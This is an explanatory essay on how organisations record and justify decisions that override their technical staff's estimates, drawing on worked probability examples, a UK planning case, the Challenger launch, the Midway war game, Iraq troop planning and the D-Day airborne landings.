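# Recording and justifying decisions that override technical staff estimates

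## What counts as overriding an estimate, and why write it down

Overriding a staff estimate means deciding against what an organisation's own engineers, planners, analysts or safety testers have estimated. For example, a council might approve a housing scheme that its planning officers wanted to make smaller, or a company might release an AI model that its testers would have held back. The best-known case is probably the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which NASA approved after engineers at the firm that built the shuttle's boosters had argued against it. The person in charge is usually entitled to decide this way, but it isn't always possible to find out afterwards what the staff thought, who decided otherwise, and why.

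A *staff estimate* is a judgement by technical or planning staff of how likely, large, costly or slow something will be. A *recommendation* is what the staff advise doing about it and, unlike an estimate, includes a view of how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of chemicals and other health hazards have long separated the two as risk assessment and risk management. According to the National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a committee of the US National Research Council first set out the basic definitions systematically in 1983.

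An *override* is a decision by someone with authority to act against a staff estimate or recommendation they know about. It can be more cautious than the staff's advice or riskier, and it can reject one condition of a recommendation while keeping the rest. The *decision owner* is the named person who has the authority to make the decision and answers for it. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control of the leading AI laboratories, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) insist that the owner be a person and not a committee, a function or a job title, because a committee tends to leave no one responsible. The *override record* is a document, written before anyone acts, that sets out the estimate, how the decision departs from it, the reasons and the owner.

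### Disputing the number or disputing the trade

Suppose staff put the chance of a loss at 10%, the size of the loss at 200 and the benefit of going ahead at 15, all in the same units. The expected loss (chance times size) is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so they advise against going ahead. The manager might go ahead anyway because she believes the estimate is wrong and the chance is really 5%. This is an *override on the facts*. Or she might accept the 10% but value the benefit at 25, which is an *override on the weighing*.

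| | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Benefit | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10% | 20 | 15 | No |
| Manager, override on the facts | 5% | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Manager, override on the weighing | 10% | 20 | 25 | Yes |

The manager does the same thing in both cases but needs to give different reasons. To override on the facts, she needs evidence that the estimate is wrong, such as a test the staff had not seen, a fault in their method, or a run of similar estimates that came out too high. That evidence must also lower the estimate enough to justify going ahead. With a loss of 200 and a benefit of 15, the break-even chance is 7.5%, so lowering the estimate from 10% to 8% is not enough. To override on the weighing, she needs no new evidence about the risk, but she does need to explain what the benefit is, why it is worth 25 rather than 15, who would bear the loss, and why she is the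 right person to make that trade for them.

A reviewer would also check the two kinds of override differently. An override on the facts can be tested against what happens, though a single case teaches little. The staff put the chance of a loss at 10% and the manager at 5%, so both expected no loss, and a loss would favour the staff's figure by only two to one. Over a hundred similar decisions, the staff would expect about ten losses and the manager about five, and chance can blur even that gap. For an override on the weighing, the reviewer would ask whether the benefit arrived, whether the manager had authority to set its value, and whether she values the same benefit at 25 when it favours a project she likes less. A loss would not show that she was wrong, since she accepted a one-in-ten chance of it.

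Real overrides often combine disagreements about facts and values. A manager who puts the chance at 8% and the benefit at 17 faces an expected loss of 16 and goes ahead, although neither change would have been enough alone. A dispute about the benefit can also be about facts, as when the 15 was a sales forecast and the manager expects more sales.

The planning dispute behind the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) involved both kinds at once. A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a retirement village at Farthingloe, in a protected landscape near Dover. The council's planning officers recommended approving only 365 homes, leaving out the part of the site where they thought the harm to the landscape would be most acute. The council's economic advisers had told them the smaller scheme would still be viable. The developer's consultants replied that the cut would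 reduce the land value from £5.85m to minus £3.03m, but the advisers considered this and stood by their analysis. In June 2013 the planning committee voted to approve all 521 homes.

According to the minutes, three members thought that a cut could jeopardise the scheme's viability and that effective screening could minimise the harm to the landscape. Both were disagreements about facts, since the advisers had found the smaller scheme viable and the officers expected screening to be "largely ineffective". The members also thought the advantages outweighed the harm, which is a judgement about importance rather than fact. But nobody recorded why they disbelieved their advisers on either factual point, so a reader cannot tell whether the committee weighed the harm its officers described or a smaller harm that it hoped for. The judges also could not be sure that the majority shared the three members'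 views. They found substantial doubt about whether the committee had properly understood the key issues, and upheld a lower court's order quashing the permission.

### What an override is not

A decision-maker who never asks for an estimate cannot override one. In one respect this is worse than an override, because later reviewers have no estimate to compare with her judgement. English law treats it as a separate fault. In the Dover case, the UK Supreme Court repeated an older rule that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information, and added that this includes allowing enough time to understand it. The Dover committee had received a report of some 135 pages only days before an evening meeting, and the judges thought it unfortunate that members apparently never considered postponing the detailed discussion of the officers' changes.

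Changing an estimate until it agrees with the preferred decision is harder to spot. In *Risk in a Free Society*, a speech he gave as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Ruckelshaus (1984) described where the pressure to do this comes from. Many regulatory statutes force an agency to act once scientists have found a risk. When the action would have dire economic or social consequences, the official responsible may be sorely tempted to ask for a "reinterpretation" of the data. Ruckelshaus compared such data to a captured spy who, after enough torture, will tell the questioner anything. In the worked example, the manager only has to press her staff to lower their estimate from 10% to 7%. The expected loss then falls to 14, the recommendation flips, and no override is recorded. Staff also revise estimates for good reasons, so what matters is whether the evidence changed between the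 two versions or someone only wanted a different answer. In an honest override on the facts, the manager leaves the staff's 10% in the record and puts her own 5% beside it, under her name.

Bypassing the review means keeping a decision from the people whose estimate would count. A manager who labels a new product a minor update, and so exempt from testing, has bypassed the testers rather than overridden them, because she has made sure that nobody asks for their estimate. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the release of an AI system is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones (which evaluations to run, which incidents to class as minor) can make the release inevitable. They also warn that a formally binding policy can still be routinely bypassed.

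They want the record to show whether the decision-maker accepted a challenge, overrode it or ignored it. Under the definition used here, a decision owner who reads a warning and ignores it has still overridden it, but without explanation. An open override leaves the estimate intact and makes somebody answerable for departing from it. A rule that makes open overrides too painful may therefore push managers to avoid asking for estimates, pressure the staff or bypass them.

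### Why an override can be right

The person making a decision is often responsible for more than the staff were asked to consider, so an estimate alone does not settle what to do. Ruckelshaus counted engineering feasibility and social, economic and political factors as part of risk management, and rejected the idea that analysts find a "right" decision which officials must then take. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), independent scientific advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate to decide on a wide range of factors, of which science is only one. In return, ministers should explain their reasons publicly, particularly when a decision is inconsistent with the advice, and should represent the evidence accurately in doing so. A minister inclined to reject a scientific committee's advice should normally meet its chair before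 the final decision. The duty to explain remains a key element of the UK government's *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees*, updated in July 2026. The 2010 principles cover only independent advisers, so they do not apply when a minister overrules her own department's analysts.

The decision-maker may also know something the staff do not. In Tacoma, Washington, a copper smelter with about 600 workers was emitting arsenic, and the agency found that even the best available technology would not reduce the cancer risk to a level the public might accept. Only closing the plant seemed likely to do that. Ruckelshaus held workshops in the town, and local groups proposed options that increased protection while keeping the plant open. The case shows how an official who listens to people outside the technical staff can learn of options missing from the staff's analysis. Ruckelshaus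 had not yet decided the case when he gave the speech, so it is not evidence that departing from the first analysis worked out well.

An estimate may also lean in a known direction. The Environmental Protection Agency historically made what it called conservative assumptions, with staff reporting a plausible upper bound on the risk where the science was uncertain. These assumptions compound, so if three of them each double the figure, the final number is eight times the best guess. The underlying uncertainty can be enormous. Ruckelshaus cited a National Academy of Sciences report on saccharin in which the expected number of bladder cancers from a given daily dose over 70 years ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000. A manager who knows that the staff's 10% is an upper bound and that the best guess is nearer 5% has a good reason to override the estimate on the facts.

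An official who corrects for the caution in an estimate is doing the technical work that the separation of assessment from management was supposed to keep her out of, a difficulty Ruckelshaus admitted he had not solved. The caution was itself a value judgement, as are many smaller choices in an assessment. He noted that a cancer specialist and a public health epidemiologist can read the same animal data and reach quite different conclusions. Facts and weighing are therefore harder to separate than the worked example suggests. If staff have already padded the 10% to be safe, and the manager then demands a safety margin on top, she counts the same caution twice. Ruckelshaus's remedy was to have analysts present a range of probabilities and state their assumptions, so that the decision owner at least knows what kind of number she is departing from.

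None of this makes a particular override a good one. Anyone can claim private knowledge or a higher aim, and whether people who depart from estimates do better than the estimates is an empirical question.

### What the record is for

When a decision-maker follows the staff's advice, the staff's report normally contains the reasons. The UK Supreme Court relied on this in explaining why councils need not write out reasons for every planning permission. In 2013 the government had dropped a duty to summarise those reasons, partly because officers' reports typically gave far more detail. When a committee disagrees with its officers, their report no longer explains the decision, so an override record should supply the missing reasons. It can be short, because the court thought it would normally be enough for a committee to explain the points on which it differs from its officers.

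The record is first useful before the decision is made, because writing it makes the person deciding check her reasons. A manager who has to finish the sentence "the staff estimate 10%, I think 5%, because" may find that she has no reason to give. The Dover judgment, written by Lord Carnwath, quoted with approval a model code for English councillors, under which anyone proposing a decision against officers' advice should identify their reasons clearly, give them before the vote and have them recorded. An appeal judge in an earlier case had worried that duties of this kind would deter public-spirited volunteers from serving on councils and slow down the planning system. Lord Carnwath answered that councillors need rational grounds anyway, and that stating them is neither novel nor unduly burdensome. That seems right for someone who already has reasons, but it doesn't show how often writing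 them down changes the person's mind.

After the decision, the record serves accountability, which Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. In the Doody case, on which the Dover judges drew, the House of Lords considered how the Home Secretary set minimum terms for prisoners serving mandatory life sentences after hearing the trial judge's recommendation. The Lords held that a prisoner must learn what the judge had recommended and why the minister had decided as he did, because otherwise the prisoner would have virtually no way to tell whether the decision had gone wrong.

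Timing matters because, as Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency*, a record written later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. US courts apply a similar rule to federal agencies, which may later elaborate on the reasons they gave when they acted but may not add new ones. In the Dover case, the council argued that it could still provide its reasons retrospectively, but the judges noted that it had not tried to do so in the years since it granted the permission.

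Brandes also separates the adequacy of reasons from the merits of the decision, which protects decision owners as well as exposing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a later review should judge the decision by what the owner knew and how she treated the warning, so that she can use the record to defend a reasonable choice that turned out badly. They add that a record alone gives only answerability, and naming the owner achieves little if the record can't lead to consequences.

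The last purpose of recording overrides is to learn across cases. The UK Supreme Court wanted public explanations of contested permissions partly because such decisions are likely to shape how councils apply policy later. An organisation that keeps both numbers, the staff's 10% and the manager's 5%, can eventually count how often each side was closer to the outcome. If it also notes which overrides were about the weighing, it can compare how much weight its managers gave the same benefit in different cases.

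Learning and accountability can conflict, because people write more guardedly when they expect a forum to judge them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had seen their organisation change as a result thought the change was an improvement. Some, though, had colleagues who altered what they recorded and when, put events into flattering categories, or made false entries.

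## Historical cases of overridden engineers and military planners

Few overrides are as well documented as NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reprints long stretches of testimony from the people who argued about the launch the night before, so readers can follow who knew what almost hour by hour. The records of other famous cases are much less detailed. Nearly everything known about the Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway comes from a single unreliable witness.

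### The argument over Challenger's seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Thiokol certified the boosters to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, who reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

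On 27 January the forecast for the launch site fell to an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C). This worried Thiokol's engineers because of the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the seals had been at 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the first ring and left long arcs of blackened grease between the two. Boisjoly, one of the engineers who made the case that night, explains their reasoning in *Telecon Meeting*. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to press into the gap it has to seal. The gap also widens as pressure builds in the booster, so the engineers trusted the backup ring for only about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition and thought it would probably be useless by 330 milliseconds. If the cold delayed the first ring long enough, gas could burn past it when the backup ring could no longer be relied on.

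At a teleconference that began at about 8.45 that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching until the seals reached 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The engineers expected the seals to be at 29°F at nine the next morning and 38°F at two in the afternoon, but did not claim to know at what temperature they would fail. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said that he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Some of the existing results weakened his case. Gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and four ground-test motors had fired without any such leak at seal temperatures between 47 and 52°F, although workers had repaired the putty in those joints beforehand. The recommendation therefore rested on an estimate that the seals would perform worse at lower temperatures,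 by an unknown amount.

Managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation. George Hardy, the centre's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that Thiokol's data did not change the existing case for flying. He also remembered objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might then have to wait until April. He doubted that anyone in Utah had heard that part. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, had already declined to recommend a launch. He now asked for five minutes off the line, and the private discussion in the Utah office lasted about thirty minutes.

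Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, opened the private discussion by calling for a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again. Thompson used a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly used photographs of the blackened grease, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four executives, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

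The executives had an argument that they felt had not come across earlier. Thiokol had tested rings with pieces cut out of them, and a ring still sealed with a cut of 0.125 inches, a little over three times the worst erosion from the January 1985 flight. Boisjoly answers that the engineers were worried about whether a cold ring would seat in time, not about erosion.

Lund later gave the commission a more revealing explanation. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night Thiokol's managers found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. There was too little data to prove either case, so once the burden of proof was reversed, the same inconclusive evidence that normally meant no launch now meant launch.

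Kilminster read the new recommendation over the phone, and Hardy asked for it in writing. The fax Kilminster signed is the closest thing to a record of the override. He conceded that the seals would be 20°F colder than in January 1985, that they would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might get past the first ring. He countered that there was a margin for erosion, and simply asserted that the second ring would seat if the first did not. He recommended launching and wrote that the boosters would not differ significantly from those of January 1985. He did not mention that Thiokol had recommended a 53°F limit earlier that evening or that engineers still supported it, and he did not identify who had decided to abandon it.

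The fax did not mention the engineers' disagreement. When Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked on the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that he disagreed with some of Kilminster's statements and hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe, but nobody deciding about the launch would read it. He told the commission that he did not dispute that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, kept arguing for a delay until NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern.

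Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the spent boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy explained that the cold seals broke no written launch rule and needed no waiver, so the issue belonged at his own level, where he had dealt with it. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it, and Lucas saw the fax. He was outside the launch chain of command and did not pass the information on. Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center. A booster joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members.

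The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the Challenger launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. Strictly speaking, these officials did not override the engineers, because the objection never reached them and the contractor appeared to support the launch. The contractor's executives in Utah had overridden the engineers. Their fax justified the decision on technical grounds and did not mention the value of launching on time. Yet the commission concluded that they had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. If so, nobody recorded the real reason, which was how the executives weighed the risk against the customer's wishes.

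### Failure odds a thousand times apart

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers ranging from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that if management's figure were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

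The division between engineers and managers was less clean than that range suggests, because engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. The estimate with the most data behind it was for the boosters. NASA's range safety officer had counted failures among earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Because the shuttle had two boosters, its risk from them was double the risk from one.

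NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. They had written that the probability of success for crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they contrasted numerical probabilities with engineering judgement. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes a broader resistance to probabilistic risk analysis at NASA and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

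Mulloy's 24 successful flights could not settle whether the engineers' or management's estimate was right. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row would still succeed nearly four times in five. The loss that followed was much stronger evidence, because it was a thousand times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under management's.

Feynman also objected to the margin that Thiokol's managers had relied on. NASA and Thiokol called it a safety factor of three, because a ring would still seal with about three times the erosion found after the January 1985 flight. Engineers normally include a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they cannot foresee, but nobody had designed the O-rings to erode at all. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, and the uncracked two-thirds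 are not a safety margin.

### Pressure on the night, or years of drift

Investigators have disagreed about why competent people let this happen. The evidence of pressure on Thiokol comes mostly from the evening of 27 January. Lund said he had never before had "those kinds of things" from Marshall, and that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. McDonald, in testimony that the Rogers Commission published, said Thiokol was directed to reassess its data because NASA would not accept the 53°F limit. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the private discussion. Mason thought Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy remembered an ordinary technical argument in which nobody was prevented from speaking. None of these accounts settles the matter, because they all come from people with a great deal at stake. Still, within about half an hour and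 without any new test, Thiokol dropped a recommendation that Kilminster had backed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case in 1986 on the assumption that it was misconduct. From the commission's report, she told Hond (2025) in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it looked as if "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded instead that the accident came from a mistake. Each time a flight came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers put the damage through the proper reviews and judged it an acceptable risk, and the next review started from that judgement. In her account, they followed the rules and still gradually came to accept a defect they would once have refused to fly with, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

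Much of the official evidence fits her account. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings among the parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it placed a formal launch constraint on subsequent flights because of seal erosion, and Mulloy then waived it six times in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Rogers Commission described how managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk.

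Feynman found that NASA had also gradually relaxed its standards for the main engines. The US aviation authority counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When many blades cracked, NASA's reviewers began to count only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that Marshall should have passed the warning up, but identified the underlying problem as several years of poor technical decisions rather than poor communication. Information about the faulty joint had reached all levels of shuttle management, including through a detailed briefing at headquarters, and no one had suggested grounding the fleet. The report found that the formal flight review had followed established procedure, which supports Vaughan, but also that the drive for 24 launches a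 year had created pressure throughout NASA, which supports her opponents. It admitted that Congress had helped to create that pressure.

Vaughan's account also raises a problem about blame. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, Allinson complains that she reduces the launch to business as usual by administrators following bureaucratic habit. He has a point, at least about the last few hours. The executives in Utah had heard a specific warning about this launch. They could have kept their first recommendation, and Hardy had just told them he would not launch against it.

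The two explanations mostly cover different periods, and both may be right. Years of accepted damage could explain why the photographs no longer alarmed anyone in management, and pressure could explain why Thiokol changed its position so quickly. But they suggest different remedies. Sending Aldrich the engineers' 53°F limit along with the managers' reversal would have helped against pressure. A record of each decision would have helped less against drift, because NASA already had formal waivers and each new one resembled the last, so somebody above Mulloy needed to see all six together.

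### The war game before Midway

In May 1942 Japanese commanders rehearsed their planned attack on Midway, an American base in the Pacific, in a four-day tabletop game aboard the battleship Yamato. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to Admiral Yamamoto, ran the game as chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) tells the usual story. The player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which kept Akagi afloat. Kaga stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, in the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers.

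This story about an arrogant commander is almost too neat, and it rests on the account of one man, Fuchida Mitsuo, who led Akagi's air group and attended the game. He described it in a book he co-wrote in 1951. If anyone kept records of the game, they did not survive the war. Historians have since found several errors in Fuchida's accounts. He wrote that Japanese aircraft at Midway were minutes from taking off when American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that the Japanese aircraft were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard USS Missouri. And he had a reason to make Ugaki look bad, because he was writing for Japanese readers who had lost faith in their wartime leaders.

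The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a different version, in which the player on the American side did what Admiral Nimitz later did in the real battle, an umpire ruled the move "impossible", and the Japanese got their lost ships back. The two versions differ on whether Ugaki's side rejected a dice result or an opponent's plan. Dismissing the plan would be far more serious.

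Rob Doane, the museum's curator, argues that the ruling was sound even if Fuchida told the truth. The attackers in the game were land-based bombers. In the battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude without hitting a ship, because such bombers could not hit a warship manoeuvring at speed. Nine hits was a very lucky result, and an umpire could reasonably reject it.

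That is a good reason for the override, but Doane gives a different one. In his account, Ugaki did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive and was confident that the carriers could defend themselves. Both beliefs proved badly wrong once dive bombers arrived. Ugaki may also have known how poorly high-altitude bombers did against ships, but without a note from the time, nobody can say whether that was one of his reasons. The most striking evidence of that weakness, the B-17s' failure, came a month after he ruled.

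The rules for converting dice rolls into hits were based on someone's estimate of what such an attack could do, and the nine hits Ugaki overrode were one draw from that estimate. If he thought the rules overstated the bombers' effectiveness, he should have changed them for every attack of that kind. If he thought the roll was a fluke, reducing the number of hits did no harm to the forecast, but his side lost the chance to ask what the fleet would do after losing two carriers, however that happened.

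Matthew Caffrey, a professor of wargaming, makes roughly this criticism but concedes that Ugaki was right about the B-17s. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a war-gaming blog, quotes him and argues that the planners did learn something from the game, because they ordered Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case American carriers appeared. A reader's comment on the post cites the historian Alan Zimm's defence of bringing Kaga back, which is that there was no point in rehearsing the later operation without her.

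Fuchida's broader complaint is harder to answer, if he is believed. He wrote that Ugaki frequently set aside the umpires' rulings, and that every operation in the games went through without the slightest difficulty. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the exercise "four days of scripted silliness". Any one of Ugaki's rulings might have been correct, but if all of them favoured the plan, he was more likely protecting it.

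### Troop numbers for Iraq

On 25 February 2003, less than a month before the United States invaded Iraq, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how large a force would be needed after the war. Shinseki left the exact requirement to the commanders in the region but suggested "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". He cited the country's size and ethnic tensions that could cause further trouble.

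Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told the House Budget Committee that such figures were "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to conceive that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. He argued that Iraq had no record of the ethnic fighting that had tied down peacekeepers in Bosnia, that Iraqis would welcome the Americans, and that other countries were likely to help. Most of these are factual claims he made publicly before the war, so readers can check them against what happened, which makes his account of his reasons better than the one Thiokol's executives left. But his central reason was weak, because defeating an army and policing some 25 million people are different jobs, and the second can take more soldiers than the first.

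Shinseki's figure was close to earlier planning. The war plan that US Central Command had inherited from the 1990s called for roughly 400,000 troops, though accounts vary. During 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, pressed General Tommy Franks, the regional commander, to make the force smaller and faster. In the summer after the invasion, the United States had about 150,000 troops in Iraq. The override is difficult to trace to one moment or one person, because Shinseki advised but did not command the operation, Wolfowitz was defending a plan that others had made, and the number came down through many revisions.

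*The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), the Army's own history of the war, concluded that commanders never had enough troops to defeat the Sunni insurgency and the Iranian-backed Shia militias at the same time. That supports Shinseki's view that the planned force was too small, though it doesn't show that several hundred thousand soldiers would have been enough. Other decisions, such as disbanding the Iraqi army in May 2003, gave the troops more to do than the planners had assumed.

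### Eisenhower and the airborne landings

About a week before the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944, Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded its air forces, tried to stop a planned landing of two American airborne divisions. They were to land by parachute and glider behind Utah beach, in an area the Germans had recently reinforced. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, recalled in his memoir *Crusade in Europe* (1948) that Leigh-Mallory expected to lose at least half the paratroopers and some 70% of the gliders. Leigh-Mallory put his objection in a letter, and Eisenhower answered it in writing.

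Eisenhower told Leigh-Mallory that he was right to raise the hazards, but that the airborne attack was essential to the whole operation and must go on. He asked him to work out with the army and troop-carrier commanders every measure that might reduce the danger. Without the airborne troops, the men landing at Utah might not have got off the beach, and Eisenhower thought that giving up Utah would put the entire invasion at risk. He overrode Leigh-Mallory on whether the attack was worth the danger, and his reply offered no rival forecast. In his memoir he also disputed the forecast, writing that experience in Sicily and Italy did not support so much pessimism. He may well have thought so at the time, but he published it after he knew the result, which is the problem Brandes describes with reasons written down late.

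The losses were far below the forecast. German fire and accidents brought down only 2 or 3% of the transport planes, although many pilots dropped their men far from the intended zones. The two divisions had about 2,500 men killed, wounded or missing on the first day, fewer than one in five of those who landed. Even that figure overstates the losses from the landing itself, since it includes casualties from a day's fighting on the ground and missing men who later rejoined their units. Leigh-Mallory later told Eisenhower he was glad to have been wrong.

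The result counts against Leigh-Mallory's estimate. It tells us less about Eisenhower's judgement, because he had committed to going ahead even if the estimate was right. To assess his judgement, we would need to know how much the airborne troops helped the Utah landing and whether a less dangerous plan could have done the same. The letters do show what Leigh-Mallory feared and why Eisenhower overruled him. Eisenhower was just as clear about the invasion as a whole, and drafted a note for use if the landings failed in which he took all the blame.

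### Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

Most well-known overrides ended in disaster, which is largely why they are well known. Suppose that managers override their staff 1,000 times and that 50 of these decisions end badly. Investigators and historians write up 25 of the 50 failures but only ten of the other 950 cases. More than 70% of the overrides in the resulting 35 case studies would be failures, although the true failure rate was 5%. These numbers are invented, and no archive of ordinary overrides exists that could supply real ones.

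The Challenger engineers' argument with NASA focused on flights whose seals had let gas past. Among those flights, temperature did not look decisive, since one had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F. Flights with undamaged seals were also relevant because they showed how often warm launches went well. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data. Its example comes from a 1989 article in which the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley found strong evidence of a temperature effect in the earlier flights. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

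Uneventful overrides are hard to find even when someone recorded them. Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six flights before Challenger, and all six returned. Few people outside NASA would have heard of those waivers if the next flight had returned too. In 2006 NASA launched another shuttle over the recorded objections of its chief engineer and its head of safety, and the crew returned safely. Cautious overrides are rarer still in the literature. When a manager cancels a launch that her engineers thought safe, there is no accident to investigate and usually no way to tell whether she was right.

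Counting the overrides that ended without incident would not be enough either, because the failure rate for overrides has to be compared with the rate for decisions that follow the staff's advice. If 5% of overrides end badly, that is worse than a 1% rate for decisions that follow the advice, but better than a 10% rate. Managers also tend to override in harder cases, where the staff disagree or the deadline is close, and such cases might go wrong more often whoever decides. A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was good. Feynman compared NASA's confidence after each safe return to that of a man playing Russian roulette, for whom surviving one shot is little evidence that the next is safe. Historians can make the opposite mistake, because people judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended in disaster, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

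These cases are better evidence of how overrides go wrong than of how often they do. Challenger shows that an objection can go unreported from one level of management to the next in a single night, and that a signed document can contribute to this. That would be worth knowing even if 99 in 100 overrides turned out well. To measure its own failure rate, an organisation would have to keep every staff estimate, including those that managers followed and those that nobody had reason to revisit.

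## Preserving the staff estimate before the decision

An organisation can keep an estimate only if somebody has written it down. Many estimates exist only as a remark on a call or a line on a slide, and the nine hits in the Midway war game are known only from one man's memory. If staff write out their estimate in full and lock it before the decision meeting, a manager can still override it, but the staff's number and the manager's will both be on file.

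### What to fix, and when

Suppose the 10% chance of loss in the earlier example is the chance that a new water pump fails in its first year. A complete estimate could be as short as this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Chance that the pump fails within 12 months of installation: 10% |
| Range | 5% in a mild winter, 30% in a hard one |
| Assumptions | One winter in five is hard; crews inspect the pump every month |
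| Evidence | 40 bench tests, none of them below −5°C |
| Authors | Three named engineers |
| Disagreement | One of the three puts the chance at 20%, because the tests used new seals |
| Date | 3 March, a week before the decision meeting |

The 10% is an average over the two kinds of winter (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). A manager with a reliable forecast of a mild winter can use 5%, the engineers' own figure for a mild winter, without overriding anyone, but one who puts the chance at 5% whatever the weather is overriding them on the facts. If the engineers had written only "10%", nobody could tell which manager was overriding them.

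The other lines also help the manager. Nobody tested the pump in a hard frost, so the 30% must be mostly judgement, and she might reasonably ask for a cold test before arguing about it. The dissenting engineer's 20% shows that the staff disagree, and if she wants to use 5%, she has two arguments to answer. The recommendation belongs in a separate paragraph or document, so that she can reject the advice without anyone having to change the estimate.

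Locking an estimate means that nobody edits it afterwards. If new evidence arrives, staff issue a second version with its own date and a note of what changed, and the first version stays on file. Someone who doesn't report to the decision owner should hold a copy. The lock should come before the decision owner sees a draft, since a manager who comments on three drafts can change the number substantially before the meeting. If she finds a real mistake, staff can correct it in the second version, where later readers can see that they fixed an error and did not just give way.

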